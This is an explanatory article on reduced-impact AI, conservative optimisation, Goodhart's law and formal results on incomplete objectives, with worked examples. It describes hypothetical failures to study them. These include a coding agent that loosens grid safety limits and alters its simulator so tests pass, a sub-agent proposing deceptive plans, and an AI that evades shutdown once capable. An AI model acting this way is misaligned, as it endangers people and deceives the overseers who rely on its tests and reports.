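# Reduced impact and conservative optimisation: limiting an AI so that stated and unstated objectives stay correlated

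## What are stated and unstated objectives, and how could limiting an AI keep them correlated?

Reduced impact and conservative optimisation are two ways to make an AI system safe when its designers have given it an incomplete goal. A reduced-impact AI pursues the goal while changing little else. A conservative optimiser searches less hard for the best possible score, or stays close to behaviour people already know. Both belong to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers proposed them because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, and an AI that works hard enough on a partial list may wreck whatever the list omits.

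In January 2016 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, illustrated the problem with an AI driver told to get a passenger to the airport as fast as possible. The instruction specifies only travel time and leaves out limits on speed and acceleration, the traffic rules, and the survival of the passengers and everyone else on the road. A human driver would take these into account without being told, but an AI that minimises only travel time has no reason to.

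Armstrong calls the travel time a *stated objective* and the omitted things that people care about *unstated objectives*. Some objectives go unstated because they are too complicated to specify, such as keeping people healthy, and others because they never came to mind, such as arriving alive. The unstated objectives are typically more important. A third category, *free variables*, covers quantities that people do not care about for their own sake. An AI that had to protect every free variable could not drive at all, because every drive raises the entropy of the universe and, in a petrol car, the level of carbon dioxide in the air. People may care a good deal about the effects of the carbon dioxide, but Armstrong counts the level itself as a free variable.

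### Why omissions usually do no harm, and when they start to

People often give incomplete instructions and still mostly get what they want. Armstrong's explanation is that in ordinary conditions, an unstated objective either hardly changes or moves together with the stated one. Passengers' survival hardly changes on trips to the airport, so a self-driving car could train on a great many normal trips without encountering a driver who killed the passengers. As an example of objectives that move together, Armstrong pairs "their heart is beating", which is easy to state, with "they're alive and healthy", which is what people want. Similarly, a collision makes a car late, so an AI that aims only to be punctual will, up to a point, avoid collisions.

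Extreme optimisation can break the correlation between stated and unstated objectives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, the solution will often push the others to extreme values. Travel time doesn't account for the passengers' comfort, but harder acceleration shortens the trip, so a search for the shortest trip increases acceleration until it reaches a physical limit. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Jessica Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) gives the example of a paperclip factory, whose output correlates with its usefulness to the owner until the output becomes enormous.

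An unfamiliar environment can also break the correlation between stated and unstated objectives, even without strong optimisation. On an empty motorway at night, for example, there is no traffic, so reckless driving is less likely to cause delays and arriving quickly depends less on driving cautiously.

Armstrong's case for limiting an AI follows from this. If the AI leaves the typical environment roughly as it found it, the unstated objectives that hardly changed before should still hardly change, and those that were correlated with the stated objective should stay correlated. The approach is attractive mainly because the designers do not have to list the unstated objectives, or even know what they are.

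### A small example with numbers

Armstrong's *Goal completion* (2016) replaces the car with a rocket in a world small enough to calculate by hand. The example also illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, here the rocket's autopilot. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the rocket's position on a loop of 100 squares and its velocity. An *action* is something the agent can do in a turn, such as accelerating by a whole number between −3 and 3. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives each turn, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Many set-ups discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t turns ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number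 below 1.

The rocket starts at rest, 36 squares from a space station, and has to dock at velocity zero. It loses 1 point for each turn before docking. It loses 10 points for speeding up or braking by 2, because some passengers are uncomfortable, and 1,000 for doing so by 3, because some of them die. Suppose the designers specify only the penalty per turn. That penalty is the *proxy reward*, which the agent optimises. The full set of penalties is the *true reward*, which expresses everything the designers want. Without discounting, the quickest routes score as follows.

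| Strongest acceleration the route uses | Turns to dock | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| 2 | 9 | −9 | −89 |
| 3 | 7 | −7 | −6,007 |

Armstrong describes the first two routes, though he gives 13 turns for the gentle one, apparently counting the docked turn. The deadly route follows from his rules and consists of three turns at +3, one turn of coasting and three turns at −3. By the proxy reward, each row improves on the one above it. By the true reward, the agent loses 80 points to discomfort to save three turns, and then several lives to save two more.

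The example is useful because the two rewards are equal on every route, fast or slow, as long as the rocket never accelerates by more than 1. The correlation is perfect on these gentle flights, so records of ten thousand of them would not show that it fails at an acceleration of 2.

Several later proposals compare actions by their *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy, usually the best one available. If the rocket is at its starting point, time is the only penalty and the strongest acceleration is 2, then accelerating by 2 towards the station has a Q-value of −9. Staying put for a turn has a Q-value of −10, because the rocket loses a turn and then has the same trip to make.

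Staying put is an instance of the *do-nothing action*, often written ∅, which researchers use as a baseline for measuring how much any other action changes. Doing nothing is not always harmless. A rocket that approaches the station at velocity 8 and then does nothing will fly past it, and a driver who does nothing at 100 kilometres an hour will probably crash.

### Limiting the change, or limiting the search

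Armstrong's two causes of failure suggest two remedies. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) treat these as separate research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Under "impact measures", they ask what would lead a system to pursue its goals with minimal side effects, meaning changes the task did not call for. Under "mild optimization", they ask how a system could stop once it has achieved its goal pretty well, rather than spend further resources on the absolute optimum. Their example is an AI that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. It might rent computing power and work through possible remedies, or it might spread robotic laboratories that run experiments very fast and damage the biosphere. An impact measure would penalise the laboratories because they change so much. A mild optimiser would probably never propose them if renting computers works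 well enough.

Both remedies are forms of what Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein had earlier called error tolerance, which means designing an AI to avoid serious harm even if its objective is somewhat wrong. Neither tries to get the objective right, which is the work of value specification.

A reduced-impact design for the car needs a *baseline*, such as the world in which the car stayed in the garage, and a *deviation measure*, which expresses the difference between the actual world and the baseline as a number. The AI subtracts an *impact penalty* proportional to that number from its reward. Injured pedestrians and dented vehicles increase the penalty. The AI still searches as hard as before, and may examine a billion routes and choose the one with the highest reward after the penalty.

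A conservative optimiser could work without measuring pedestrians or vehicles. Its designers might record how people drive to the airport and have the AI choose among the quicker recorded drives, instead of the quickest drive physically possible. The recorded behaviour serves as a *reference policy*. Because the recorded drivers avoided hitting pedestrians, the car does too.

One remedy can work where the other fails. A reduced-impact car on an empty road might corner and brake at the limit of its tyres all the way to the airport. It hits nothing, and an hour later the city looks almost the same as if the car had stayed in the garage, except that its two passengers are bruised and sick. Whether the car is penalised for this depends entirely on how much weight the deviation measure gives to two sick people in a city of millions. The conservative optimiser would not have driven like that, since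 hardly anyone does.

A million conservative cars could together block ambulances even if each one drives as a considerate person would. For example, the record might show that local drivers sometimes took a quick short cut past a hospital, so every car in the fleet takes it. The record doesn't show that this would block ambulances, because only a few people at a time had ever used that street. A penalty that compared the city with and without the fleet could have caught this. This is a reason to use both remedies at once, though the designer then faces the difficulties of both.

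Taylor and colleagues want methods that still work in systems far more capable than today's, and they consider a method unsatisfactory in the long run if it depends on the system failing to think of some strategy. An impact penalty alone has trouble meeting this standard because the system still searches hard for high-scoring plans, and exploiting a loophole in the deviation measure can raise its score as much as finding a better way to do the task.

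### How far from familiar is too far?

"Close to familiar behaviour" needs a number too, and the usual choice is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. Write P(x) for the probability that the AI does x, and B(x) for the probability that the reference policy does x. Then

D_KL(P ‖ B) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / B(x) ),

where the sum runs over all the things either might do. The ratio inside the logarithm expresses how much more often the AI does x than the reference policy does, and the formula averages its logarithm over the AI's own behaviour.

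Suppose human drivers take the ring road 90% of the time and a short cut 10% of the time. An AI with the same habits has a KL divergence of zero. If it splits its trips evenly, the divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. If it always takes the short cut, the divergence rises to log(1/0.1), about 2.30. KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the roles of the evenly split AI and the human drivers gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. If the AI ever does something that the reference policy never does, such as driving along the pavement, the divergence is infinite, however rarely it happens. A limit on KL divergence therefore rules out such actions entirely, but only restricts how much more often the AI can take unusual ones.

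KL divergence does not account for how bad an outcome is. Suppose each trip ends in either a safe arrival or a fatal crash, and human drivers crash once in 10,000 trips while the AI crashes once in 100. The divergence is about 0.036, less than a tenth of the divergence from splitting its trips between two roads, even though fatal crashes are a hundred times as common. Keeping the divergence small protects passengers only to the extent that small departures from familiar driving are safe.

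### What both remedies take for granted

The case for reduced impact assumes that someone can define "little change". In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) look for a general definition that would keep a powerful AI from modifying the world extensively, even when its goal is simple or dangerous. This is difficult because every trip the car makes moves air, wears down tyres and raises entropy. If the measure counts all of these effects, the car stays parked, even though staying parked also has effects, such as making the passenger miss a flight. If the measure counts only changes on a list the designers have drawn up, they still have to write down what people care about, which they hoped to avoid. A workable definition has to exclude the free variables without needing such a list.

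The other assumption, which conservative optimisation also makes, is that the correlations hold in the region where the limits keep the AI. The true-reward column shows that they do in the rocket world. Designers of real systems have no such column, so they infer from a record in which things went well that things will go well under an AI that stays close to the conditions in that record. Even in the typical environment, a correlation can be looser than it appears. For example, a beating heart usually accompanies good health, but a coma patient in an ordinary hospital also has one.

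Armstrong thought of these methods as somewhat indirect. He would rather have an AI that works out the unstated objectives from human behaviour and acts on them, so that nobody has to hope that unseen correlations hold. His later work on concept extrapolation, discussed in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), concerns how an AI could extend what it has learned to situations unlike those it learned from. The rocket example shows why a record of ordinary behaviour is not enough for that. Human pilots in the example never accelerate by 2 or by 3, so their flights don't show which of the two is worse. This doesn't matter if the rocket only accelerates gently. But Armstrong also imagines it carrying medical supplies that someone at the station desperately needs. The gentle route would then use up three turns that the patient may not have, but an autopilot allowed to go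 faster could not tell from the record which accelerations are merely uncomfortable and which are fatal.

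## Why does optimising a stated objective break its correlation with unstated ones?

The rocket's proxy reward matched its true reward on every gentle flight, but the two diverged once the autopilot accelerated harder. Correlations can break in other ways, and the remedy depends on the cause. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In each, somebody cares about a goal G but can act only on a measure M, and optimising M destroys the statistical relationship between the two.

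### Four mechanisms

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise in the measure. Suppose M is G plus an error, where G and the error are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An AI searches through many plans and picks one with M = 4. On average, half of that is error, so the designer should expect G = 2. A plan with M = 6 would have G = 3 on average. The gap between M and G widens as the AI searches harder, but the higher-scoring plan is still the better choice.

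Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental mechanism, because no inexact measure can avoid it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a commentary on Garrabrant's earlier list of the four mechanisms, objects that this is just the unavoidable cost of an imperfect measure, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. That seems fair when errors are normally distributed, since optimising the measure harder then never reduces the goal. It is less fair when very large errors are common, since optimising the measure can then reduce the goal, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

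*Causal Goodhart* occurs when M and G are correlated but raising M does not raise G. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, gives an example from language models. Answer length may correlate with quality because informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model, a network that learns to predict how people would rate an answer, may therefore give longer answers higher scores. An AI that optimises this score can then write longer answers that are no more informative.

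*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a very high M takes the world out of the conditions in which people observed the correlation. For example, wind speed has one relationship to height near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so extrapolating from low-altitude measurements gives wrong predictions higher up. The rocket fails in the same way, since discomfort and death enter its true reward only above an acceleration of 1. Extremal failures can also happen without such a boundary. A gentle curve looks straight over a short stretch, but a straight line fitted there will be badly wrong further along.

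*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second agent with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. With AI, the second agent could be part of the system itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an imagined AI that creates a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent might propose plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it. Gao and his co-authors did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because they judged their models too weak to manipulate the proxy, but they warned that their measurements might stop applying once models were strong enough to do so.

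### Which mechanisms the two remedies address

Reduced impact and conservative optimisation both address extremal Goodhart, because each keeps the AI close to the conditions in which people observed the correlation.

Neither remedy removes regressional Goodhart. A conservative optimiser that settles for M = 2 instead of M = 4 halves its expected error, but it also halves the expected G, so with normal errors caution only makes the expected outcome worse.

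Conservative optimisation helps against causal Goodhart if the AI keeps earning high scores in the way people earned them. For example, the longer of two answers written by people will still tend to be more informative. An impact penalty doesn't discourage padding answers, because padding hardly changes the world. It could help where the AI's own intervention breaks the correlation. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. A penalty on changing the region's wind would discourage this.

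Both remedies are weak against an adversary. An impact penalty depends on a measure of impact, which the adversary can also learn to exploit. A reference policy is only as good as the behaviour it is based on, which the adversary may have influenced. Searching less hard lowers the chance that an AI finds a manipulation by accident, but it offers little protection against a sub-agent that is looking for one.

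### When an incomplete objective is certain to do harm

The four mechanisms are ways a correlation can fail, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when failure is unavoidable. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but a constraint, such as limited time or money, stops all the attributes from increasing together. The designers give a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot increases the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

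Suppose a robot divides ten hours of staff time a day in a care home between cleaning (s hours) and keeping residents company (c hours), so s + c = 10. Its objective includes s but omits c. The true value is ln(s) + ln(c), so each extra hour of either activity is worth less than the one before.

| Cleaning, s (stated) | Company, c (unstated) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
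| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

As cleaning rises from two hours to five, the true value also rises, and a designer who watched only this stretch would think the objective was good. Beyond five hours the true value falls, and beyond eight the home is worse off than at the start. The true value has no lower limit, because every further tenfold cut in company reduces it by another 2.3. The decline happens without noise, an adversary or any sudden change in the rules.

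Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with *sensitivity*, which is how much the true value rises when an attribute takes up a little more of the constrained resource. At two hours of cleaning, an extra hour is worth about 1/2, and the hour of company it replaces is worth about 1/8. At five hours, the two are worth the same. At eight, the values are reversed, but the robot keeps adding hours of cleaning because its objective gives company no weight.

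They first prove that if the robot's changes settle at some state, every unstated attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could still exchange some company for cleaning. This may be tolerable if the minimum is high. For example, if a rule guarantees residents three hours of company, the robot stops at seven hours of cleaning with a true value of 3.04, which is higher than when it began. The robot does harm overall only if company can fall below two hours.

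Their main theorem therefore has two conditions:

- For every level of true value, the set of feasible states that reach this level is *compact*. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction leads somewhere either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one unstated attribute has a sufficiently low minimum.

When both hold, the robot eventually brings the true value down to any given level, however low. This happens for every choice of stated attributes and every algorithm, as long as the proxy is continuous and always increases with the stated attributes. Compactness is also necessary for the general guarantee. Without it, a robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level. If the care home's true value were s + c, for example, an hour of cleaning would fully replace an hour of company, and the total would stay at 10.

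Diminishing returns are usually enough for compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to both value and resource use, and each further unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources. The care home meets all of these conditions. The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the system maximises the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, these two end at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every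 pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the true value ended below its starting level.

Two of the model's assumptions favour this conclusion. The first is that more of the proxy is always better, so the theorem does not cover a robot whose objective is five hours of cleaning and no more. The second is that reducing any unstated attribute always frees resources for the stated ones. The theorem therefore applies only where stated and unstated objectives compete. It does not cover Armstrong's punctual driver, for whom safety supports the stated objective because collisions cause delays.

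### Remedies within the same model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every unstated attribute constant, an idealised form of reduced impact. If its proxy measures the value of the stated attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. In the care home, however, this robot does nothing when all ten hours are in use, because any extra cleaning would take time from company. If it started with two hours of cleaning, six of company and two idle, it could use the idle hours for cleaning and raise the true value from 2.48 to 3.18. In practice, the harder problem is holding constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult to do reliably.

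Their other remedy lets people replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot might destroy a great deal of an unstated attribute for a tiny gain in a stated one, and only switching it off immediately is sure to prevent that. They therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces an unstated attribute only when that helps it raise a stated one. If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small changes by an efficient robot are sure to improve the true value. In the care home, people would include cleaning in the first proxy and stop the robot at five hours.

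With more attributes, this process can stall before it reaches the best state. Combining the two remedies prevents this. In each round, people state only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant. The true value then converges to its maximum. This requires people to know how much each attribute currently matters, and the robot to change the world slowly enough for them to react and to let them change its objective.

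### How much information a safe proxy would need

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure, in bits, how much a designer would have to specify to make a proxy reward safe. In their model, an *outcome* is a complete course of events, such as all the prompts, data and logs that a coding agent will ever encounter. The *environment* determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The true reward, r\*, gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward, r̂, in advance. The agent then learns the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues call these objectives *consequentialist* because they score only outcomes. Training a system to imitate human actions would instead score the actions themselves.

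The analysis compares the agent with two baselines. An *uninformed policy*, such as a neural network with random settings, contains no information about the environment or the true reward. If such a network controlled a humanoid robot, the robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward that any uninformed policy can achieve.

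The other baseline is a capable agent with an uninformed goal. If the same robot were superintelligent and maximised a random function of its camera images, it might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise or want. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true reward from optimising an uninformed goal, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case.

Marklund and colleagues define *catastrophe* as performance below a safety threshold V†, which can lie anywhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. The definition is relative, so if the threshold is close to V₀, an agent that does slightly worse than the robot on the floor counts as catastrophic. The definition is most useful if pursuing a random goal competently is much worse than behaving at random, which the robot story makes plausible but the theorems do not prove.

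Their more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there may be far too many other failures to rule out one at a time.

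Theorem 1 expresses the difficulty as a lower bound:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D_KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2) ).

The left side is the *mutual information*, the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. The designer has to supply at least this many bits. On the right, p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, which is the probability that a capable agent could bring about that exact outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, and the KL divergence compares two such coins.

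Suppose p is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by p gives a bound of about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case explains the multiplication. Imagine a million batches of outcomes, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. An agent picking at random from that batch would get a safe outcome 1% of the time. The designer wants the outcome that scores highest on the proxy to be safe half the time, which requires the proxy to contain at least 2.33 bits of information about the batch. But the designer does not know which batch will be attainable, and information about one batch does not help with another, so the proxy needs at least 2.33 bits for each batch, or 2.33 million bits in total.

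The bound of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs, so that amount is not impossible by itself. If the designer answers yes-or-no questions, each answer carries at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 2.3 million answers. The case that the amount is prohibitive depends on more extreme numbers, such as an attainability of one in a billion, which raises the bound to 2.3 billion bits.

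For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But their formula measures the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe it fully. If one outcome in 100 is safe, about 6.6 bits are enough. Reaching one terabyte would require safe outcomes to be as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. They may be that rare if one counts every conceivable log file, including gibberish, but the theorem takes the rarity as an input.

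### Does knowing one outcome help with another?

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. For example, a designer who had observed ten thousand safe drives to the airport would have learned nothing about another drive that differed from all of them by one second. The proxy can still correlate with the true reward, but only for outcomes the designer has supplied information about.

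The case for limiting an AI depends on correlations that extend from recorded situations to similar ones. Theorem 1 assumes these correlations away, so it cannot be evidence that they fail. It also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem of independent rewards, and Theorem 2 partly addresses it. They divide the outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The agent knows the division, so information about one safe drive applies to every drive in its cell. The bound has the same form, but p is now the probability that the agent can reach an outcome in the most attainable cell.

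They argue that this hardly changes the bound. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and suppose the outcomes within a cell are always equally attainable. Then the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them. The cell is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound in the example is still 2.3 million bits.

The conclusion changes a great deal if the outcomes in a cell become attainable independently of one another. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, a cell of 1,000 outcomes is attainable about 0.1% of the time, and the bound falls to about 2,300 bits. A cell of a million outcomes is attainable about 63% of the time, and the bound is less than 4 bits. Real outcomes presumably lie between becoming attainable all together and becoming attainable independently, and the theorem does not determine where.

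A reduced-impact goal such as "the grid runs much as it did last year" describes an enormous number of outcomes, and a capable agent could probably reach some of them in almost any environment. If people value them about equally, these outcomes form a cell with an attainability near 1, and the lower bound nearly disappears. Theorem 2 would then give no reason to think that writing a safe proxy needs millions of bits. The proxy still wouldn't be easy to write, because the designer would have to define the cell.

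Theorem 2 still treats resemblance as all or nothing. A drive slightly rougher than a safe one either has exactly the same value or falls into another cell, in which case the safe drive provides no information about it. Real correlations weaken gradually, and Marklund and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Limiting the optimiser

The same paper offers a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' Law*. Instead of maximising the proxy outright, the agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

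λ · (expected proxy reward) − D_KL(P ‖ P₀).

Here P₀ gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent follows P₀. Suppose there are two such policies, with expected proxy rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. The agent chooses the higher-scoring one 50% of the time at λ = 0, about 55% at λ = 1 and about 88% at λ = 10.

Theorem 3 holds for any information budget, however small, as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually turn out. Under this condition, some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero give the agent an expected true reward above V₀. An agent with a very poor proxy can therefore still do better than uninformed behaviour if it doesn't optimise too hard.

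For the proof, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy that equals the true reward times a small number η, plus independent noise. A small enough η keeps the information within the budget. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the policies in P₀. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of optimisation helps.

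The theorem proves that a suitable setting exists but doesn't show how to find it, and the gain may be tiny. The proxy is also chosen for the proof and has only random errors, as in regressional Goodhart, whereas a designer's actual proxy may have systematic ones. If η were negative, for example, the true reward would fall from the start under the same formula.

Marklund and colleagues connect the result to two existing practices. Developers often penalise a language model during reinforcement learning for departing from its earlier behaviour, and they also stop training early. How well the penalty works depends partly on how common very large errors in the proxy are. Quantilizers instead limit optimisation by choosing at random among the better familiar actions.

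The paper's abstract extends its results to any objective from a modern industrial training pipeline. This is a strong claim, because the catastrophe theorems concern an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy completely. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often deploy systems with fixed parameters that are not explicitly optimising such an objective. They consider it an open question whether these systems behave as if they were optimising one.

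In the care home, a limit of five hours of cleaning is best, and any limit below eight leaves the residents better off than the two hours they started with. Both numbers depend on the value of company, so a designer who had thought only of cleaning could not have calculated either.

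## How can an AI's impact on the world be defined, and can a low-impact AI still be useful?

In the care home, the right limit on cleaning depended on the value of company, which the designer had overlooked. An impact penalty is meant to work without that knowledge, so its definition of change must cover even things the designer never thought about.

The simplest definition of an AI's impact is how far the world has moved from its starting state. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designers could subtract from its reward the distance d(s_t, s₀) between the room's present state and its state when the robot started, which saves them from listing every such accident. This protects the vase,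 but it penalises the robot for every change, whoever causes it. If people come in and rearrange the chairs, the robot can raise its score by putting the chairs back or by keeping the people out.

A better baseline is the future in which the robot stands still. The people then move the chairs in both futures, so the chairs add nothing to the penalty. But stopping suddenly can do harm, as it would for a driver at speed. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest that the baseline could instead be a policy already known to be safe, even if it does the task badly. The penalty also depends on how the designers describe the room. A spinning fan counts as unchanged if they record its speed, but as constantly changing if they record the position of its blades.

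### Every action changes the whole future

A useful measure of an AI's impact has to pick out important changes, and a more detailed description of the world does not help with this. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that everything an AI does or fails to do physically affects the whole future to some degree, because particles end up in different places and the differences compound. The measure has to distinguish a slight leftward shift in the atoms that make up the US president, which hardly matters, from the AI escaping and eliminating humanity.

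A definition of impact also has to pick out predictable changes. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but many minor accidents could have swung the same election, and the AI couldn't have known which candidate its choice would help. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count this as high impact, so they look at changes the AI could have predicted.

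Arbital's *Low impact*, an analysis by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains how a penalty on the number of variables an action affects can fail as an AI becomes more capable. A simple AI models few causal links in the world, so it calculates a larger penalty for messy plans than for tidy ones. A more capable AI works out that every action affects everything in its future. All plans then receive the same maximum penalty, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The AI behaves as if it had no penalty, although it passed its tests when it was simpler, and by then it may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

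### A penalty on a limited goal

Armstrong and Levinstein's AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ is the weight on impact. They require u to have an upper bound, and performance close to that bound should be fairly easy to achieve. If u were simply the number of paperclips the AI made, enough paperclips could outweigh almost any penalty. In Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), an earlier version of the idea, u rises with the number of paperclips up to a thousand and then stays constant, so the AI gains nothing by making more.

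The baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X if the signal arrives and ¬X if the gas blocks it. Since ¬X is possible, the AI can estimate what would probably happen in the world if ¬X occurred.

If the AI failed to start (¬X), its designers would probably try again, so that world would soon contain the AI as well. The AI would have to leave these later attempts out of its calculation. Armstrong and Levinstein would also put the AI in a sealed box so that people cannot see whether it is running. Otherwise, people would react to its existence, and the two worlds would diverge before the AI had decided anything.

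### Formulas for R

One way to define R is to divide possible worlds into cells, using a huge number of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values, written V_w, belong to the same cell, whatever their atoms are doing. R is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

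R = max_w | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |.

Io's rotation is included, though few people care about it for its own sake, because an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing at least some of the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein think that constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or billions of them. The variables don't need careful definitions, because the AI only compares their values in the two cases. The Shanghai numbers, for example, could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire.

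The AI must estimate each probability before subtracting, as Armstrong had explained in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of ten coasts, each with a probability of 10%, and switching the AI on changes which coast it hits in a way nobody can predict. Each coast still has a probability of 10%, so R is 0. If the AI instead estimated how much the two actual worlds would differ, it would expect a large difference, since the hurricane would probably hit another coast. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) agree that a measure should count only predictable impact. But their version of this formula averages the differences between worlds, so it seems to count the hurricane's change of coast as impact.

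The formula also works poorly with many variables. Ten variables, each equally likely to be high or low, make 1,024 cells with a probability of about 0.001 each. An AI that fixes one variable at "high" doubles the probability of half the cells and rules out the others, so R is only about 0.001. Fixing five variables gives an R of 0.03, and fixing all ten gives 0.999. The AI can therefore control half the variables for about 3% of the maximum penalty, and with billions of variables the percentage would be far smaller. Comparing the variables one at a time would raise R to 0.5 for fixing one of them, but R would still be 0.5 for fixing all ten.

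Another approach is to measure how important it is to know whether the AI is on. Before an election, the name of the next president is normally a more important fact than some complicated pattern of lights and sounds that could hack the human mind. If a superintelligent AI were about to take over, the pattern would be more important. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula uses a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds, and a large set ℱ of facts that are compatible with both X and ¬X:

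R = max | E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X) |, over all u′ in 𝒰 and all S ⊂ ℱ.

For example, if a function scores human health from 0 to 1, and its expected value is 0.80 with the AI on and 0.81 with it off, the gap is 0.01. R is the largest gap across all functions and all sets of known facts. Later proposals use a similar set of goals, but measure how well the agent itself could still pursue them.

To protect what people care about, 𝒰 has to include something close to it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose functions likely to include actual human values, with a variety of others added as a safeguard. But careless additions can do harm because R is a maximum. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing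 every human is a trivial change compared with displacing so much mass. If 𝒰 contains a function for planetary positions, and the AI cannot avoid changing that function's expected value by 0.5, it can change the expected value of every other function by up to 0.5 without increasing R.

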